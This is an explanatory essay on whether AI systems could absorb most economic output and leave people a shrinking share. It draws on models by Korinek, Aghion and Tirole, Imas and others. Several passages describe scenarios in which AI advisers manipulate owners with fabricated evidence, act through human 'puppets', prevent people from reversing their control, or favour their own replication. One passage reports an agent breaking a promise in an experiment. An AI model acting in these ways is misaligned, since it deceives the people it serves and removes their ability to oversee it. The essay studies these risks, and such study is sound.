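# Who gets the output when AI systems produce mainly for themselves: how people could lose their share, and whether institutions could prevent it

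## Background: who receives output, and what controlling it means

The output of an economy is everything it produces in a year, from bread and surgery to cranes and software. People do most of the work behind that output, and nearly all of it eventually serves people. AI systems could come to do the productive work, both mental and physical, and most of what they produce could go into chips, power stations, robots and more AI systems. Output could then grow very fast, but how much of it people would get is an open question.

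Most economic writing on automation is about who gains from it and who loses. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) raise the further possibility that AI systems will use a growing share of resources for purposes that do not serve human consumption. In their account, people first lose their work, then their place as the main users of output. Absorption means using up output to maintain, improve or multiply an entity, whether a person who eats or a machine that draws power. The human share is the fraction of total output that serves people, directly or indirectly.

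### How output reaches people today

Statisticians measure a country's output in two ways, by how it is used and by the income it generates. The two totals match because whatever one party spends, another receives. Output is used for consumption, such as meals, haircuts and schooling, or for investment, such as factories, houses and data centres. The income consists of wages for human work and income from capital, which means produced things used in production, such as buildings, machines, robots and software. Income from land, which nobody produced, is usually counted as capital income too. Governments tax both kinds of income and pay some of the proceeds to households as pensions and benefits, which changes who can claim output without adding to it.

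*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output in the United States, and that the labour share, the fraction of income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. The paper takes these figures as a sign that the economy consists mainly of people producing for other people. People can buy things because they can do useful work, and firms make what people want because people can pay. An AI system that does the same work more cheaply breaks this cycle, because firms no longer need to pay people wages for that work.

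Capital income combines the normal return, which is just enough to make someone invest, with rent, which is whatever an input earns above what was needed to bring it into use. Suppose nobody would build a warehouse for a return of less than 5% a year. If the warehouse stands on the last free plot beside a port and earns 12%, the extra seven percentage points are rent. Korinek and Lockwood rely on this distinction because a tax on the normal return discourages building, while a tax on rent doesn't affect the decision to build.

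The table uses invented round numbers to compare an economy today with two possible futures in which AI systems have raised its output tenfold and its population is unchanged. Consumption includes public services. Subsistence, the resources people need to stay alive, is set at 30 units a year for the whole population.

| | Today | Future with richer people | Future with destitute people |
|---|---|---|---|
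| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages after tax | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| People's capital income after tax | 30 | 100 | 5 |
| Transfers to people | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Total reaching people | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| of which consumption | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| of which investment for people's later use | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Absorbed by machines, with no human use at the end | 0 | 800 | 980 |
| Human share | 100% | 20% | 2% |

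In this example, people today earn 60 in wages and 40 from capital before tax, and the state takes 10 from each and pays out the 20. In the middle column, wages have fallen by more than half, but people have twice as much as before because they own some of the capital and the state collects more on their behalf. Their share of output, however, has dropped to a fifth. The right-hand column has the same output, but people own almost none of the capital and the state collects almost nothing for them.

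Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write similar accounts as an equation. People's income equals after-tax wages, plus transfers, plus after-tax income from capital and from AI services, excluding the fraction of each of these last two that outsiders own. The obvious outsiders are foreign investors. A country whose mines belong to shareholders abroad, for example, can have high output and poor inhabitants. If an autonomous AI system keeps its own earnings, the equation deducts them in the same way, and the effect on people in the country is the same.

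### When investment no longer ends with a person

Investment uses steel and labour now without producing anything for people to consume this year. It still serves people, because a firm builds a factory to sell what it makes, and if the buyer is another firm, that firm has its own customers. The blogger Scott Alexander follows one such chain in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its shareholders are saving for retirement, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then imagines the chain without people. Algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, robots replace the workers, an automated fund holds the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. Every sale would still have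 a buyer and the statistics would still show growth, but none of the output would reach a person.

Alexander doubts that an economy would drift there on its own. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so all of them should trace back to human demand unless a closed loop forms by accident. An example would be a maker of mining robots that accepts steel as payment and a steelmaker that accepts mining robots. He worries more that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from a customer, and each is slightly out of line with what the layer below it wants, the hundredth could be far from what the customer wants. His first argument is also about how companies come into being, so it is weaker for existing companies whose human customers have lost their incomes.

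A high rate of investment does not by itself mean that people lose out. A family that saves most of its income still owns its savings, and a society could put most of its output into robots and data centres for twenty years and live far better afterwards. Such investment counts towards the human share as long as people will be able to draw on the proceeds and eventually do. If the proceeds are reinvested in more machines every year without end, people never consume them, even if they own the shares. The two cases can look the same in any single year.

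Recent American figures are ambiguous in this way. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown 2026) reports a revised estimate of annualised output growth for the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate was 3.4%, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4% and residential investment down 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) attributes the fall in residential investment to data centres squeezing out home building. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8%. So machines and houses were competing for the same resources, which matters to anyone looking for a house. But data centres sell their services to people and to firms with human customers, so these figures do not establish that the human share of output has fallen.

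### What "own use" means

Machines produce "for their own use" when output goes to their upkeep and growth. They need not want anything to do this, and they can still leave less for people. Economists usually treat people and machines differently, counting a worker's lunch as consumption and a robot's replacement battery as investment. In slides from a 2018 conference, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek instead treats both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and notes that absorbing resources requires no consciousness. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* he puts it more simply: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity."

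Output could flow to machines in this way simply because AI agents are aimed at the wrong goal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes agents that pursue a measurable proxy for what people want and divert capital and computing power towards it. Past a certain degree of misalignment, each additional agent uses more resources than it adds in output that people have verified. The paper calls the result a hollow economy, in which measured activity booms and crowds out real consumption.

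Whether that would be bad is a separate question, because the human share measures only what people get and not what anyone else deserves. The same paper allows for a "successor view", on which consumption by AI agents also has value and a shift of resources towards them could count as an improvement. Someone who expects future machines to have lives worth caring about might accept a smaller human share for that reason.

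### Inequality, a shrinking share and destitution

Discussions of AI and income often confuse three different losses. The output that reaches people may be distributed more unequally among them. People may receive a smaller share of total output, even while growing richer. Or their incomes may fall below subsistence. Any of these can happen without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

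Inequality among people is the most familiar of them. Economists often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues cite US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for holdings of public stock. Each person has only one brain to hire out but can accumulate shares without limit, so a shift of income from wages to capital tends to widen the gap. The human share could stay at 100% throughout, even if a few owners spent the entire output of an automated economy on themselves while most other people went hungry, because those owners are people.

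Measures of inequality among people, such as the Gini coefficient, can improve while the human share disappears. Growiec and colleagues sketch a dual economy in which autonomous AI systems accumulate capital alongside people and respect their property. Human work and human-owned capital carry on much as before, and inequality among people may decline after an initial rise. But the human part of the economy is comparatively stagnant, and the AI part grows so much faster that the human share tends towards zero.

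Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people keep their wealth, perhaps through capital ownership or a basic income, but lose influence over what the economy does. They regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standard falls, because humanity could no longer direct most resources to ends of its own choosing. Some will disagree, because people with twice today's income would be better off than they are now, even if they received only a fifth of the total. But that argument holds only if the arrangement lasts, and people who hold a small and shrinking share of an economy's resources may find it hard to defend what they have.

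The same group use the term "absolute disempowerment" for the case where people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. A change in relative prices could cause this. Korinek points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. Someone whose income buys ten times as much computing as before could then afford less to eat, particularly if AI systems are bidding for the same land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues add that supply chains on which only people depend might decay from neglect. Average output per person would not show these problems, so a test of subsistence has to look at the goods people can actually obtain.

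### Nominal and effective control

The table's rows for capital income assume that people who own an asset can take the income from it, but legal title alone doesn't guarantee that. Nominal control is the legal right to decide about resources, and effective control is the ability to make the decision happen. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled the gap between the two in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), using the terms formal and real authority. In their example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve what the divisions propose without real scrutiny.

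In the model a principal, say an owner, hires an agent to look for projects, and only the principal has the right to choose. With probability *E* she learns enough to judge the projects herself, and she then picks the one that suits her best, worth *B*. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who is informed with probability *e* and recommends his own favourite. She accepts, since picking blindly would be worse. From his favourite she can expect only a fraction *α* of *B*, where *α* measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

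*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

Suppose *B* = 100 and *e* = 0.9. An owner who understands four decisions in five (*E* = 0.8), with an agent whose interests half coincide with hers (*α* = 0.5), can expect 89. If decisions become so numerous and intricate that she understands only one in twenty (*E* = 0.05), she can expect about 48. If *α* also falls to 0.1, she can expect about 14. Her legal rights are the same in all three cases. The less an owner understands, the more her income depends on how far the agent's interests coincide with hers.

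Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, but they analyse overload as one cause of lost control, and AI systems could greatly overload the people supervising them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and too large in scale for people to oversee closely. The law may hide this loss of control. Korinek observes that company officers, judges and legislators must currently be natural persons, and he expects some professionals to become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI system's conclusions. Growiec and colleagues mention AI systems that might act through human "puppets". In such cases, the share register and the list of directors would still show people in every position.

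Legal title still gives people some control. One reply to Alexander, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), objects that if people own the iron ore, the robots in his steel-and-robot loop could not multiply without human approval. That is right as long as the owners can refuse to sell and enforce their refusal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the principal can always overrule the agent, and she defers only because she knows less. An owner who could no longer enforce her decisions would be in a worse position than any principal in the model. People can also have effective control without title, as managers do over companies they don't own, so banning AI systems from owning property would not by itself stop them from deciding where output goes.

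Whether people could lose their share in practice depends first on whether an economy can keep running without human customers. Even if it can, AI systems would still need some way to gain control of production. The outcome then depends on what people could still receive through work, ownership and the state, any one of which might be enough if it kept working. Where these fail determines what could be done about it, whether through rules on AI property, taxes or other forms of ownership.

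## Checking whether an economy could run without human customers

A common objection is that such an economy would stop by itself, because production needs buyers and people without wages cannot buy. Robert Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, asks where demand will come from once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and reports that the AI people he meets have no answer. The writer Martin Ford argued earlier that the people who rely on jobs for income also buy the products. If Reich and Ford are right, people have a safeguard, because firms that impoverished their customers would lose sales, and automation would stall long before machines absorbed most of what the economy produces.

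Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out what a collapse of this kind would require, starting with an imaginary island. A hundred workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Self-operating nets replace the fishers, who move to harvesting coconuts. Then an automatic harvester leaves the workers with no jobs. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

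Imas then gives a numerical example. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. When wages make up 60% of income, average spending per extra dollar is 62 cents. Spending that doesn't depend on income is 38, so output settles at 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. If wages fall to 5% of income, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Prices also fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so spending that doesn't depend on income rises only to 40. Output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

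This result depends on what happens to the money that owners don't spend. Imas first assumes that none of it goes into investment. When he adds investment, output can stay at 100 only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than half. Falling interest rates would normally encourage that, but rates may not be able to fall far enough, in which case output shrinks to about 37. He concludes that weak demand is likely to slow growth but unlikely to shrink the economy. Shrinking it would take almost total automation, owners who want nothing more, and governments that don't respond.

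He treats investment of more than half of output as unrealistic unless profitable projects become far more numerous. But investment would be that high in an economy that puts most of its output into chips, power stations and robots. Although an owner can have enough fish, an owner or an AI system that wants more computing capacity may never have enough.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht (2026) responds to a Citrini Research scenario that described "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. He objects that output always equals income, so income that workers lose goes to owners, who consume some of it and save the rest. Data centres already absorb hundreds of billions of dollars of those savings. Albrecht means this as reassurance that the economy won't collapse, and it does answer Citrini, but it also undercuts the hope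 that a shortage of customers would protect people.

The objection is still partly right about particular industries. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a sector whose workers spend more of their income on its products than its owners do. In this model, displacing workers reduces spending on the sector, including the sales of firms that have not automated. A restaurant chain or a maker of family cars could fail for this reason, while a maker of transformers for data centres might have record sales.

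### An older version of the dispute

More than a century ago, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky took this reasoning to its extreme. He imagined an economy in which machines have replaced every worker but one, who keeps them all running. The capitalists restrict their own consumption to accumulate faster. Coal and iron are then used to produce more coal and iron, year after year, until the deposits run out. Nikolai Bukharin quotes this passage in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925) in order to attack it.

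Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, complained that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a table, copied from Marx with different figures, which could be continued for as long as the ink and paper lasted. She had a point, because a table in which supply matches demand doesn't show that real markets would keep them matched. Bukharin objected that production for its own sake would be meaningless, and that the last worker might as well spend his days spitting at the ceiling. He also insisted that production ultimately serves consumers, because more machines mean, for example, more linen. That holds if somebody builds looms, but Tugan-Baranovsky's capitalists build mines and foundries, and calling these pointless doesn't explain why they would shut down. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* sets out the modern form of the argument, in which ever-rising investment demand makes up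 for missing consumer demand.

Workers' savings also help pay for machines, however, so automation could run short of funding even if it always had enough customers. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save for retirement out of their wages. As software displaces them, they save less, and in one simulation physical capital falls by 65% and national income ends up 4.2% below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off.

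In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when this dependence ends. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI labour income can pay for continued automation without any savings from wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that continued automation costs 30 a year. The owners of capital and AI labour earn 50 and save 40% of it, or 20. Workers earn 50 and save 20% of it, or 10, so the owners need the workers' savings to cover the cost. If further automation raises the owners' income to 80, they save 32 and can cover the cost alone. This can happen even if total output has fallen slightly, because the shift of income towards people who save a larger share of it can outweigh the loss. Edhan and Hellman distinguish this financial independence from the technical ability of machines to build more machines,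 and an economy without people would need both.

### Korinek's model

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) expresses his equal treatment of people and machines in equations. Each kind supplies work, and its population grows when each member absorbs more than the subsistence amount, *s*, shrinks when each absorbs less, and stays constant at *s*. Both kinds also need a factor whose supply is fixed, *T*, such as land or energy sites.

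In his simplest example there is a single good, which can feed a person or maintain a machine, and machines can do anything people can. Output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how productive each kind is. The exponent α is the fraction of output that goes to the owners of *T* in a competitive market. The rest goes to human and machine workers, who each receive what one more of their kind would add to output. Because *T* is fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before.

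This illustration uses invented numbers, with T = 1 and α = 1/2. A person has productivity 1 and a machine has productivity 4, and each needs 1 unit of output per period. Output is then the square root of (people + 4 × machines). A "1" can stand for a million people or machines, so the counts can be fractions.

The first case is an economy without people, in which one unit of output either maintains a machine for one period or builds a new one. One machine produces 2 units, enough to maintain itself and build another. Two machines produce 2.8 units, which supports 2.8 machines in the next period. The number of machines then rises to 3.4, 3.7 and eventually 4, where output just covers upkeep. Nobody consumes anything in this economy, yet all its output is used. For this reason, Korinek rejects as a fallacy the claim that humans are necessary to provide demand.

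The next case adds people. An economy is in a steady state when output exactly covers the needs of everyone and everything in it. Korinek calls the set of efficient steady states the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. The table compares three points on the frontier with an economy that has no machines.

| | People alone | Human maximum | Split ownership of T | Machine maximum |
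|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wage of one person (need = 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8, if anyone remained |
| Total rent on T | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Fraction of T that people own | all | all | 5/9 | none |

The human maximum is the steady state with the most people. People reach it by adding machines as long as each new machine produces more than it absorbs. One more machine adds 2/Y to output Y, which equals its need of 1 when output is 2. The economy then has 4/3 people and 2/3 of a machine, which together absorb exactly 2. The machines take a third of the output, but their upkeep still serves people, because without them the economy could support fewer people. *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (Korinek, 2018) describes people and machines as currently symbiotic, and the human maximum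 illustrates that relationship.

Machines are worth keeping only if (1 − α) × A_m / s_m exceeds A_h / s_h, which in this example means a machine productivity above 2. Below that, a unit of output would support more people if spent on food than on machine upkeep. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a rough sense of how easily real machines might pass such a test. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, not counting electricity and repairs.

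Even at the human maximum, a wage covers only a quarter of what a person needs. People live mainly on rent, which comes to three-quarters of a unit each if shared equally. Someone who owned none of *T* would starve, even though the economy would support more people than ever before.

Between the human maximum and the machine maximum, output doubles from 2 to 4 and the population falls from 4/3 to zero. Along this frontier the number of people is Y × (4 − Y) / 3, which falls with every increase in output above 2. The technology is the same at every point, and only the ownership of *T* differs. At the human maximum, people collect all the rent and the machines get only their upkeep, so it makes little difference whether people own the machines or the machines are, in Korinek's words, "emancipated but broke". At the machine maximum, the machines collect the rent, and a person would have to live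 on a wage of one-eighth of subsistence. In the column between the two, people own five-ninths of *T*, and the population is the same as before there were machines, although output has tripled.

### The iron law and its exceptions

Korinek then asks what happens in the long run if machines keep improving, now allowing for many goods and other forms of production. He finds that human wages and population both tend towards zero, a result he calls an iron law of population, after Malthus's. There are three exceptions. People survive if the economy stays at the human maximum, which means that AI systems get no property; if AI systems have no use for the fixed factors that go into food, housing and other things people consume; or if human work remains essential to something AI systems cannot do without.

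In this simple version, the number of people falls only if the machines acquire more and more of *T* as they improve. Suppose that, in the numerical example, people keep their five-ninths of *T* while machine productivity doubles from 4 to 8. Rents rise, output goes from 3 to about 5.9, and the number of people whom wages and rent can support goes from 1 to about 1.8. People with a permanent claim on part of the fixed factor therefore gain from better machines even though their wages fall.

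Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, give two reasons why people might sell land to AI systems. People may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems may earn more from the same land and so outbid any human buyer. Each sale could be a good bargain for the seller, who would be rich for a while, but the seller's grandchildren would have only their wages. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider limits on such sales, a remedy that belongs with the rules on AI property.

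The exception for resources that AI systems don't value is easy to underrate, because machines don't need topsoil itself and a data centre can be built in a desert. But the exception is limited because farmland also receives sunlight, and both food production and computing need energy and usually water. The exception for essential human work depends on how complete automation becomes, and therefore on what people could still earn.

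### How prices do the damage

The prices of land and energy are enough to cause all of this, even if nobody attacks people. Korinek and Stiglitz begin with a milder case in which machines can reproduce everything that production needs. Additional machine labour lowers wages at first, but investors then build more of the equipment that labour works with, and wages can recover fully. Workers are then no poorer than before, even though the labour share goes to zero. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, real wages fall and the owners of that resource get the gains. In the table, the wage falls from 1/2 to 1/8 while the rent on *T* rises from 1/2 to 2.

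Suppose a field yields wheat worth 1,000 a year after costs, and a data centre operator offers the farmer 3,000 to cover it with solar panels. As more farmers accept such offers, wheat becomes scarcer and its price rises until growing it pays as well as leasing out the land. A family that owns a field can use the rent to buy the more expensive bread, but a family without one has to buy it with a wage that machines are pushing down. All of this can happen in a market that is working normally. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined future in which solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops in one region after another, until most remaining people starve.

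Korinek and Stiglitz expect the early stages to look benign. AI systems would at first compete mainly for materials that people hardly use, such as silicon, and people would gain from trading with them. Programmers and owners of intellectual property might do very well. Competition for land and energy would become fierce only once AI systems had multiplied. Someone watching living standards would see them improve for years before they declined, and by then much of the land might already have changed hands.

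The same thing can happen with goods that people consume directly. Korinek and Stiglitz note that even if wages keep their value in terms of manufactured goods, rich property owners may take the homes near a city centre and leave workers with longer commutes. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with both machine-made output that keeps getting cheaper and a good in fixed supply. Owners' income adds to demand for the fixed good, so they gain access that others lose. Cheap software then does little to help a tenant, because people can end up spending much of what they save on it bidding for the same flats.

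Conditions like these were normal for most of history. In what Korinek calls the Malthusian age, technology hardly changed, land was the most valuable input, and people multiplied until one more worker produced only enough to stay alive. Industrial machinery then made human labour the scarce input, which raised its price. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek 2019) uses horses as the example of a population whose labour lost its value to machines. Horses lived in symbiosis with people for centuries, until tractors made them useless on farms and their numbers in the United States collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because people own land, at least for now, whereas horses never did, and most horses lived only as long as someone had a use for them.

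### Whether a closed loop would form

A machine-only economy that could keep going might still never start, and this was Alexander's doubt in *Ascended Economy?*. His loop of a steelmaker and a maker of mining robots is a small version of the machine maximum, with iron ore and energy in place of *T*. He grants that one such loop would be enough. He also mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was on sale for more than $20 million, which nobody had intended. But a steel loop would need mines, while that accident needed only numbers on a website.

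Alexander argues that companies trace back to human demand, so a loop without human customers could arise only by accident. A rich person could pay for one but would have no motive to do so. He also thinks that people should always be the stockholders of last resort, since they invested in the first companies, though he adds "is this right?" in brackets. He argues that an AI charity with a fixed goal of its own would have only as much influence as its share of the money.

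That share could change. If such a charity started with 0.1% of all wealth and reinvested its entire 5% annual return, while people earned the same return but consumed enough that their wealth grew by only 2% a year, the charity would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. The calculation is crude because returns would change long before then, but it doesn't assume any theft or accident.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a way in which competition could produce a loop that nobody intended. Profit-seeking firms use AI in production, including to make and promote more AI. Some machines may tilt production slightly in favour of machines. If firms cannot see this, those machines leave more copies and displace the ones that serve efficient production. According to the abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial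 Intelligence* (2023), the only stable competitive outcome without perfect transparency cuts consumption to catastrophic levels. This weakens Alexander's argument considerably, because a company founded to serve people could still end up running machines that mainly produce machines.

The Marginal Revolution post offers two replies. The first is that if costs rise as machines multiply, machines that only reproduce will find it harder to continue. The second is that people could write better contracts with machines than the model allows, since the model seems to let them respond to a deviant machine only by destroying it. Better contracts could help a good deal if owners can observe enough to enforce them. Rising costs are less reassuring, because in Korinek's example they stop the machines' growth at 4, by which time no people are left.

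### What the model leaves out

Korinek compares steady states and leaves out money, debt and the path from one state to another. A real economy might suffer the slumps that Imas describes during the transition, and a long enough slump would give governments time to act. Korinek also assumes a single good and full automation, which leaves out a practical difficulty. Machines would have to make or maintain everything they depend on, including mines, chip plants, power lines and repair shops, and if only people could supply even one necessary part, the economy would still need human work.

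People in the model respond to any extra income by having more children, unlike people in most rich societies. If the population in the example chose to stay at 1 while owning all of *T* and using machines freely, each person would have 1.25 times subsistence. Korinek's 2019 slides allow for populations that grow at their own rate unless income falls below subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could also decline if the price of space and schooling led many couples to have fewer than two children. It could shrink this way for generations without anyone going hungry, and it would be hard to say when something had gone wrong.

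The supply of the fixed factor, *T*, may grow. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people use only about 0.1% of the energy that the earth receives from the sun, and AI systems might lift one resource limit after another. But doubling *T* in the example doubles the number of people and machines in every column, so the number of people at the machine maximum is still zero. New energy sites would help people only if people owned some of them or could tax the owners.

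The model's largest omission is political, because it takes the division of *T* as given. Korinek mentions that AI systems could gain resources by accumulating property or by force, but the model includes neither process. People and their governments hold practically all the land and energy sites today, so the economy cannot reach the machine maximum until that changes.

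## Setting out how AI systems could come to control production

People could lose the use of the land, power stations and factories they now hold in at least five ways, most of which involve no crime. Owners might reinvest everything they earn, or leave so many decisions to AI systems that legal ownership gives them little control. AI systems might earn and keep money of their own. Competition might gradually push people out of production, or AI systems might take resources by force or fraud. Several of these could happen together, but each depends on different conditions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

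### Owners who reinvest nearly everything

The owners on Imas's island left machines idle once they had enough fish, but they could have used the surplus to build more machines. Suppose a few families own an automated economy that produces 1,000 units a year, and they want to consume only 100. If they reinvest the rest and output grows by 20% a year, it reaches about 38,000 units a year after twenty years. The families' consumption is still 100, but it has fallen from 10% of output to about a quarter of 1% without anyone taking anything from them.

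This takes three steps:

1. Owners' incomes outgrow their wants, which have to level off at some point. If spending on estates, gifts or private space travel keeps pace with wealth, the step has failed.
2. Owners put the surplus into AI. They need projects that still pay, so a collapse in the returns on new data centres would end the process.
3. Neither the owners nor their heirs ever draw on the proceeds. This requires heirs with the same habits and a government that taxes them lightly. A very large bequest, or a wealth tax that raises real money, would show that the condition no longer holds.

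The families could reverse course by deciding to spend or give away more, provided their machines still follow instructions. Doing so need not leave them far behind owners who reinvest everything. If two owners start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year, one who reinvests the whole return will be only about 18% richer after a century than one who spends 1% of it each year. People could therefore keep a small share of output for a very long time. Those who own nothing would still get none of it, though even 1% of an enormous output might make everyone rich if everyone had a claim on it.

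### Owners on paper

In the second scenario, people own the firms but AI systems make every decision. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains why this might happen even if each AI system seems to be doing its job. Developers can train a system by trial and error only on results they can measure, and an investor's wealth on paper is much easier to measure than her effective control over resources. Christiano imagines investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to change the world, but whose advisers only manipulate them into believing they have done so.

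An owner might tell her AI adviser to spend a year's dividends on a hospital, and then receive photographs, accounts and letters of thanks. If AI systems produced all of these and she has no other way to check, she cannot tell whether the hospital exists.

The steps are:

1. Owners hand over decisions because AI systems make them better or faster. If firms that go back to human managers do just as well, owners have little reason to continue.
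2. The decisions become too numerous and intricate for people to check. This requires that owners have no independent source of information, so auditors who regularly catch and reverse bad decisions would be a sign of failure.
3. Owners can no longer replace the systems, because too much depends on them. A firm that switches off its AI managers for a month and keeps trading would show that this point has not arrived.

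*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could build up. In its scenario, AI systems first write emails, then supervise departments, then run supply chains that no person could manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the AI systems to a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm.

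People can delegate decisions without becoming permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the people in charge. Under its definition, permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and having no realistic way to regain it, now or later. A shareholder who never reads a report but could still dismiss the board has a way to regain influence.

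In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might lose control of production. Once AI systems do the work of 100 billion employees, people have no other way to get that work done. The systems could also stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

### AI systems with money of their own

An AI system might also operate without any human owner by selling its work, paying for its own electricity and hardware, and using the remaining income to expand.

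1. The system earns more than its upkeep costs. It needs paying customers, and if its balance shrinks whenever its human backers stop topping it up, it is not self-supporting.
2. It keeps the money, either because the law lets it own property or because a person holds the money on its behalf. Banks that freeze such accounts, or nominees who walk off with the contents, would break the chain.
3. It reinvests faster than people do. Somebody has to sell it chips, power and sites, and if its wealth grows more slowly than human wealth, its share will shrink.

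There is some experimental evidence for the first step. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether AI agents would develop economic relations if nobody prescribed a strategy. They ran 24 simulated worlds for 25 days each, with six identical agents per world, using GPT models in some worlds and DeepSeek models in others. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. There were three cybersecurity puzzles a day, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, vote, run for office and give each other energy.

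In a separate world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and governed a public supply of resources, but made no transfers to each other. In the 12 main worlds, which had paid work, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived the charge. Agents also lent energy and traded votes for access to puzzles. One won an election after promising a supporter a task, left the supporter out, and later admitted breaking the promise.

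Zhang and Shang also varied the elected leader's power. In half of the main worlds the leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the leader had only a title and the system assigned them at random. Their index of inequality, an average of two Gini coefficients for access to work and for energy, was 0.085 higher where the leader had real power. But those worlds also had fewer days with no work assigned, and their longest spells of exclusion were shorter. In four further worlds, where energy no longer affected survival, there was 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds, but the agents kept competing for puzzles. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference. The agents apparently responded more to what energy and office let them do than to the words in the prompt.

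None of this shows agents starting an economy unprompted, because the researchers supplied the puzzles, the rewards and the tools for trading and voting, and their standard prompt told agents to survive. The researchers also ran only one world without work and used only two families of models. In the main worlds, the agents earned less than they used: they earned 944 units, while their upkeep and model calls came to roughly 3,800 at the stated prices. They lived mostly off their starting energy, and the average agent lasted 11 days.

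Agents outside the laboratory would have real bills to pay. Zhang and Shang mention earlier work that connects long-running agents to budgets, payments and outside income. Whether the law should let AI systems own property, and whether they would respect other people's, are separate questions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which favours a kind of company for AI agents called the "A-corp", considers the objection that such companies would accumulate resources and speed up human disempowerment. It replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, but this answers the objection only if votes still determine what governments do.

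### Competition that leaves people out

The fourth scenario does not require any AI system to want something for itself. It may begin with people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams outperform people working alone but their output reflects human values less well, important work could gradually come to reflect those values less, even while people still do some of it.

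Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of where this could lead. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they treat people badly enough. AI that replaces the work removes this dependence. It also weakens deliberate steering, since a strike achieves little once an employer can replace the strikers with AI.

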